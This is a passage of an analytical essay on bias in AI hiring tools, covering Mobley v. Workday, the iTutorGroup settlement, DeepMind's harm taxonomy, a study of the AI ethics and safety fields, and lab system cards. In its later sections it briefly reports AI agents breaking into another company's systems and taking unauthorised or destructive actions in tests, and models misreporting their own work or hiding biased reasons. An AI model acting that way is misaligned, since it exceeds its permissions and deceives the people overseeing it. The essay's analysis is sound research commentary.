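Monoculture also benefits some applicants. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm had one job to fill, and applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when every firm used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. That average leaves out everyone who found no work. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. If the firms did share a model, someone in Mobley's position would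 gain little from a hundredth application.

### Whether one vendor's bias is structural

Suppose hundreds of employers share a tool that marks down older applicants. An employer that drops the tool helps only its own applicants, but the vendor could retrain it and help everyone. So the harm isn't structural by Google DeepMind's test, under which a harm is structural only if no single change would have prevented it. If the vendor wouldn't endorse the tool's reasons for marking applicants down, the harm is probably misalignment.

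Suppose instead that the employers use models from ten developers, all with the same bias against older people. No single company could fix that bias, so it would count as structural. In Kim and colleagues' market, one shared model would shut out 75% of applicants, and a mixture of models would shut out about 20%. The test therefore gives the odd result that only the mixture would be a structural problem.

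The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. A court order against one vendor could correct a shared tool. Bone and colleagues want regulators to address bias spread across many models with standardised audits that compare firms' biases, because a single firm can hardly detect the problem. New York City already requires audits of hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues say researchers have done little work on correlations across models or on firms that share a model.

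Removing the age bias might not end the exclusion, because a tool that was fair to older people could still give the same individuals low scores at every employer that used it. This would be an example of what NIST calls homogenization. To prevent it, the vendor would have to vary the model between customers or add some randomness, and customers might complain that the product was less accurate.

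It is also unclear whether Workday's software amounts to a monoculture. Workday said it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. But it told the court that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. One of the features compares a résumé with a job posting, so the same person could score well for one job and badly for another. Lin's 2025 order treated the AI as one "unified policy", but based this only on the allegations, and she said Workday could later present evidence against it. If Workday shows that its tools work differently at each employer, the 15,000 will have less in common, and the tools will be less likely to shut out the same people everywhere.

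### An age limit in the software

The rule at issue in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* was much simpler. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to HR Dive, one applicant exposed the alleged rule after the software immediately rejected her. She applied again about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

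iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, the EEOC (2023) announced. The agency said the software had rejected more than 200 older applicants, so the payment comes to at most about $1,800 each. The company denied the allegations, and because it settled, no court ruled on them. Many news reports called this an AI case, but the law firm Seyfarth points out that the EEOC's complaint mentioned only a rule about dates of birth.

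If the allegations are true, the case fits none of DeepMind's four areas. iTutorGroup was in effect both user and developer, so nobody used the software against its developer's intent. DeepMind's researchers could fairly answer that a date-of-birth rule is hardly AI and that 200 lost jobs are far below their threshold for severe harm. But the case would be just as hard to place if the company had trained a large model to prefer young tutors.

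Suppose the company had instead pasted the applications into another firm's chatbot and told it to drop anyone who finished college before 1988, even though the provider's terms forbade discriminatory screening. That would be misuse, though the tutor would get the same rejection. The provider could train the chatbot to refuse such requests, or it could close the company's account. If the terms didn't mention hiring, someone would have to guess what the provider wanted before classifying the case.

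The table compares these cases with Lin's imaginary vendor. Its last column follows her reading of the law, which other judges may not share.

| Case | Who wants the exclusion | DeepMind's area | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company programs its own software to reject older people | The developer, which is also the user | None | The company |
| An employer uses a chatbot to reject older people, against the provider's terms | The user | Misuse | The employer |
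| A vendor secretly screens out graduates of historically black colleges | The developer | None | The vendor |
| A vendor's tool disadvantages older people by accident | Nobody | Usually misalignment or mistake | The vendor and the employers |

### The reply from discrimination law

In both cases that fit no area, the developer wants the exclusion. It isn't surprising that a developer's taxonomy leaves out such cases, since DeepMind's researchers were asking how an AI system could do harm that its maker doesn't want.

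A defender of DeepMind's paper could reply that discrimination law already covers these cases. Rejecting people for being over 55 is a clear case of disparate treatment. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* reports that when iTutorGroup settled, the EEOC's chair said the employer is still responsible "even when technology automates the discrimination". Lin's reasoning extends this responsibility to vendors. An engineer, by contrast, can do little about a developer who wants to discriminate, because the developer can remove any safeguard the engineer builds.

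This reply is mostly right about deliberate discrimination, but it holds only if somebody discovers the discrimination. The tutor could expose a crude rule by changing her birth date. If a model had weighed hundreds of details and given her a slightly low score, she would have learned much less from a second application.

The reply is weaker for bias that nobody intended. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that federal discrimination law applies to Workday, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). A year later President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to Pinto Brown PLLC's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case*. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but Mobley's case has been in court for more than three years without a ruling on whether the software discriminates.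 Some states are adding their own rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The gap in DeepMind's areas would matter most to a company that used them as a checklist. Its staff would look for hostile users and faulty models, but nothing on the list would prompt them to check what their own managers had told the software to do. Adding "harm the developer intends" would fix that, though the new entry would be more useful to the company's lawyers than to its engineers.

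## Which researchers and institutions take responsibility for bias

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley left discrimination to others when they drew up an early list of AI safety problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poorly designed systems. They said they "strongly support" work on fairness, privacy and several other topics, but that they were discussing "another class of problem". Near the end they listed fairness among related problems, many of which they described as closely related to or overlapping with accidents.

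The accidents listed by Amodei and colleagues overlap heavily with cases of algorithmic bias. One type happens when a designer gives a system the wrong objective, so that it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The hospital score fits that description, since perfect predictions of cost would still have passed over sick black patients. Another type comes from "insufficient or poorly curated training data or an insufficiently expressive model". That covers the police face search whether Cognitec had too few photographs or its software wasn't capable enough, so there is no need for the distinction that was awkward under Google DeepMind's definitions. Amodei and colleagues also suggested an experiment on keeping speech recognisers well calibrated on accented speech, which a fairness researcher might have proposed too.

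The definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is broad enough to include much discrimination. The paper seems to leave discrimination out because other researchers were already working on it, and it cites six papers on the subject. This was a sensible way to limit one paper, but readers could easily take its list of problems as a description of the whole field. Raji and Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), called it a commonly cited taxonomy. They matched three of its problems with real cases and looked for what such frameworks miss.

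Brian Christian took the opposite approach in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about getting machines to do what people want. He put a chapter on fairness near the front, before the chapters on rewards and imitation. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite the book as work on the intersection of AI ethics and AI safety, where they found almost no work.

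### Measuring the distance between two fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, up to July 2025. For AI ethics, they took every paper from the field's two main conferences since both began in 2018, 833 from AIES and 942 from FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers.

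They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how seriously a paper deals with the other field's positions, or with the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high or low engagement and integration. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

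| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalised coexistence, researchers put the two fields' topics side by side and avoid the disagreements. They might, for example, build a benchmark that tests a chatbot for both stereotypes and weapons advice without asking how the two are connected. In critical bridging, researchers work through the disagreements to find problems that both fields can work on. In radical confrontation, they reject the other field's framing, as when ethics researchers argue that talk of future extinction obscures present harm. Ethics papers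 were more than four times as likely as safety papers to take this last approach.

The two fields also use different terms. Only the ethics papers used terms for racial disparity, injustice, lack of recourse and facial recognition. Intersectional fairness and methods that involve affected people in designing a system also appeared almost exclusively in ethics papers. Backdoor attacks, unfaithful chains of thought and most research into models' internals appeared almost exclusively in safety papers. Describing the résumé study by Karvonen and Marks, which used activation editing to reduce hiring bias, requires terms from both fields.

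The fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values a system should learn. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with reward modelling, which means training a system to predict what people would approve of. Each subject appeared in only about 10% of disengaged papers. Confrontation papers also often dealt with these subjects, and some objected that nobody can combine contested values into a single target.

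Robustness, meaning how well a system holds up under attack or unusual inputs, shows the reverse pattern. A fifth of the disengaged papers addressed it, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontation papers did. The résumé experiments suggest this is a loss, because models that looked fair with a short prompt became biased when the researchers added an employer's careers page, a failure of both robustness and fairness.

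Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that papers outside the disengaged group raised discrimination and related harms more often (42% to 50%, against 35%) but contributed fairness methods less often (18% to 25%, against 30%). The individual differences weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the pattern is real, researchers who engage with the other field often mention discrimination without doing much to measure or reduce it.

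### How much the 95.4% proves

The way the researchers chose papers made some of this separation inevitable. A conference with "fairness" in its name accepts papers about fairness, and a list of safety laboratories yields papers about safety. Karvonen and Marks's study would have counted as ethics if it had been published at FAccT, but could have counted as safety if it had appeared on a safety laboratory's website. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research, though they call it a natural candidate for bridging the two fields.

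The choice of venues matters less for the four modes, because publishing at FAccT doesn't stop anyone from discussing safety research. The 95.4% figure is harder to interpret without a comparison. Most papers in any specialism don't discuss neighbouring ones, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't report a figure for another pair of fields. They describe disengagement as deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone who wrote about a technique for reading a model's activations may have had no opinion of fairness research. The figure therefore shows that researchers don't mention each other's work, but it doesn't show that they avoid it deliberately.

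The scoring adds some uncertainty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the language model had first put in a rare mode and 100 of the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), began at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasoning and changed their own score if they found it justified. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not independent checks because the model's reasoning had influenced the revised scores.

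A sample of 100 disengaged papers is also small. Even if all of them were scored correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 100 papers. More than 92% of papers would still be disengaged, so the main finding would hold. But adding 100 papers to the other 163 could considerably change the comparisons among them.

### Two institutes with new names

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

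Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said his own department would address bias through other work, including AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination.

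Britain moved responsibility for bias to another office and named that office, but critics still objected. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the AI Now Institute (2025) saw the government turning towards defence and national security. If Hogarth is right about the agency's earlier work, it gave up fairly little by dropping its focus on bias.

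Removing bias from the institute's remit has a practical drawback. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, "open or closed", and a team with a model already set up for testing could run a few thousand paired résumés through it with little extra work. A fund for remedies doesn't test models. Kyle also cited Bengio's 2025 safety report as a reason to study models that might cause harm without human direction. That report classifies both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, but Kyle kept only loss of control in the institute's remit.

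In June 2025, the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute as an office for defining AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, officials assigned the new center to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign AI systems, and guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. They did not mention bias or which other office should examine it.

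The center is still part of NIST. In its risk framework, NIST asks companies to manage bias, but the testing center's stated duties don't include looking for it.

A rejected applicant can take a discrimination complaint to a court, an equality body or an agency such as the EEOC, none of which lost any powers when the institutes changed their names. The institutes were never the main defence against discrimination, but they could have supplied evidence about models that many employers use. Bengio and colleagues similarly narrowed the International AI Safety Report a year later, so another publicly funded source of such evidence has shrunk.

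### What the laboratories test before release

That leaves much of the testing to the companies that build the models. They publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and the checks it went through before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports on "bias and integrity" under the heading "Safeguards and harmlessness", together with users' wellbeing and compliance with the company's usage policy. Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic misalignment elsewhere. This arrangement resembles the one that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and his co-authors chose in 2016. It may reflect which team runs the tests more than anyone's theory of bias.

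The contents list of one Anthropic card has three tests under "Bias and integrity evaluations": political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Only BBQ is mainly about stereotypes of social groups. In a typical item, a model might read that a young man and an old man were in a phone shop, and be asked which of them couldn't work the phone. The text doesn't give the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be known, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

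BBQ can detect a model that reasons openly from stereotypes, but it doesn't test how a model allocates opportunities such as job interviews. A model could answer every item correctly and still select "Tamika Williams" for an interview while rejecting "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. Detecting this bias requires a realistic prompt and pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

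Political slant gets more attention than discrimination. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". The post appeared while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI has run a similar test on GPT-5 with 500 prompts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Both companies have commercial reasons to care, since a politically slanted model will lose some users and the White House wants agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models. But these tests don't measure whether a model discriminates against, for example, a 58-year-old job applicant.

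The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes seven points, on matters such as cyberattacks, resistance to manipulation and alignment, but none concerns unequal treatment of different groups. In one set of alignment tests, OpenAI put the model in simulated workplaces and counted seven kinds of bad outcome. These included unauthorised transactions, leaked data and destructive actions, but not treating customers differently because of their race.

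That emphasis is understandable after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. But hidden hiring bias would fit well into one part of OpenAI's alignment work. The company measures how often a model's final report on a coding task misrepresents what the model did. A model that rejects a job applicant for one reason and records a different one has also given a misleading report, and the same team could probably adapt its methods to check for this kind of bias.

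### Who should own the problem

Shah and colleagues treat a biased loan model as misaligned, and Christian's account of alignment also includes bias. The best argument for giving work on bias to alignment researchers is that they have the tools, such as activation editing, and those who work for developers also have access to the models. They are often familiar with the causes too, since a model that copies prejudiced loan officers is an example of specification gaming.

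Alignment researchers may reduce discrimination to a defect in a model. An alignment team judged by whether systems follow their developers' intentions could count iTutorGroup's alleged age limit as a success, along with the postcode rule that a software firm knowingly kept. Both would be failures if alignment were widened to mean conformity with society's values, as Bengio's 2025 report partly did. But someone would then have to decide what society accepts when a postcode predicts both default and race, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

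Blodgett and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the 146 papers on language software they reviewed. They urged researchers to ground their work in scholarship on language and social hierarchy, and to involve the communities that a system affects. Dobbe similarly wants safety analysts to examine the managers and rules around software. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can say in general which outcomes of a general-purpose system are fair, because fairness depends on context, but that one can specify what the system's providers and deployers should each do about fairness.

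*Mobley v. Workday* supports the case for such a field. Judge Lin's main ruling depended on what "agent" means in employment law, and knowing how the software worked internally would not have helped her much to decide this.

A field of lawyers and social scientists might still fail to examine hidden bias in models. An employment lawyer, for example, would have found Claude's reasons for rejecting Todd Baker plausible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found hardly any ethics papers that used the newer methods for looking inside language models or monitored their chains of thought.

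Outsiders found much of the hidden bias, so this objection is only half right. Social scientists were using paired résumés to test employers for bias decades before anyone tested chatbots, and Hofmann and colleagues borrowed their dialect method from linguistics. Neither method requires access to a model's internals. Outsiders are less able to repair the biases they find, and they may miss biases they don't think to test for, such as a preference for Spanish speakers.

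Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to work on shared problems. They expect this to help connect the communities, but leave open whether the communities can or should also form closer ties or reconcile their outlooks. One of their examples is conflicting safeguards, for which they quote an earlier finding that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased models against marginalised groups. A safety team that filters offensive text and an ethics researcher who measures prejudice against African American English may therefore be working on the same filter without knowing it. Another example is the collective behaviour of many AI systems, including systems that fail in the same way because they share components. Only six papers that engaged with the other field addressed this, though it is close to the question of what happens when many employers buy similar hiring tools.

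When two sides share responsibility for a problem, each can leave it to the other. After Kyle's decision, people at least knew which department to complain to. Sharing may also be unequal, because AI companies control access to their models and could invite ethics researchers to comment without changing anything. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise a version of this risk, in which people cite the other field's concerns as cover. They also accept that confrontation may sometimes work better than bridging the divide, and that funding, which they didn't study, may be a main cause of it.

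Sharing responsibility is more likely to work if each party has a definite task. For a hiring tool built on a language model, the developer could run paired tests under realistic prompts and fix any bias they reveal. Each employer could compare results among its own applicants, whom the developer never sees, and courts or regulators could decide which gaps are unlawful. The EU will require something similar for hiring tools from December 2027, though mainly from vendors. In the United States, developers have a reason to avoid testing, because a test that finds a gap may give plaintiffs evidence against them.
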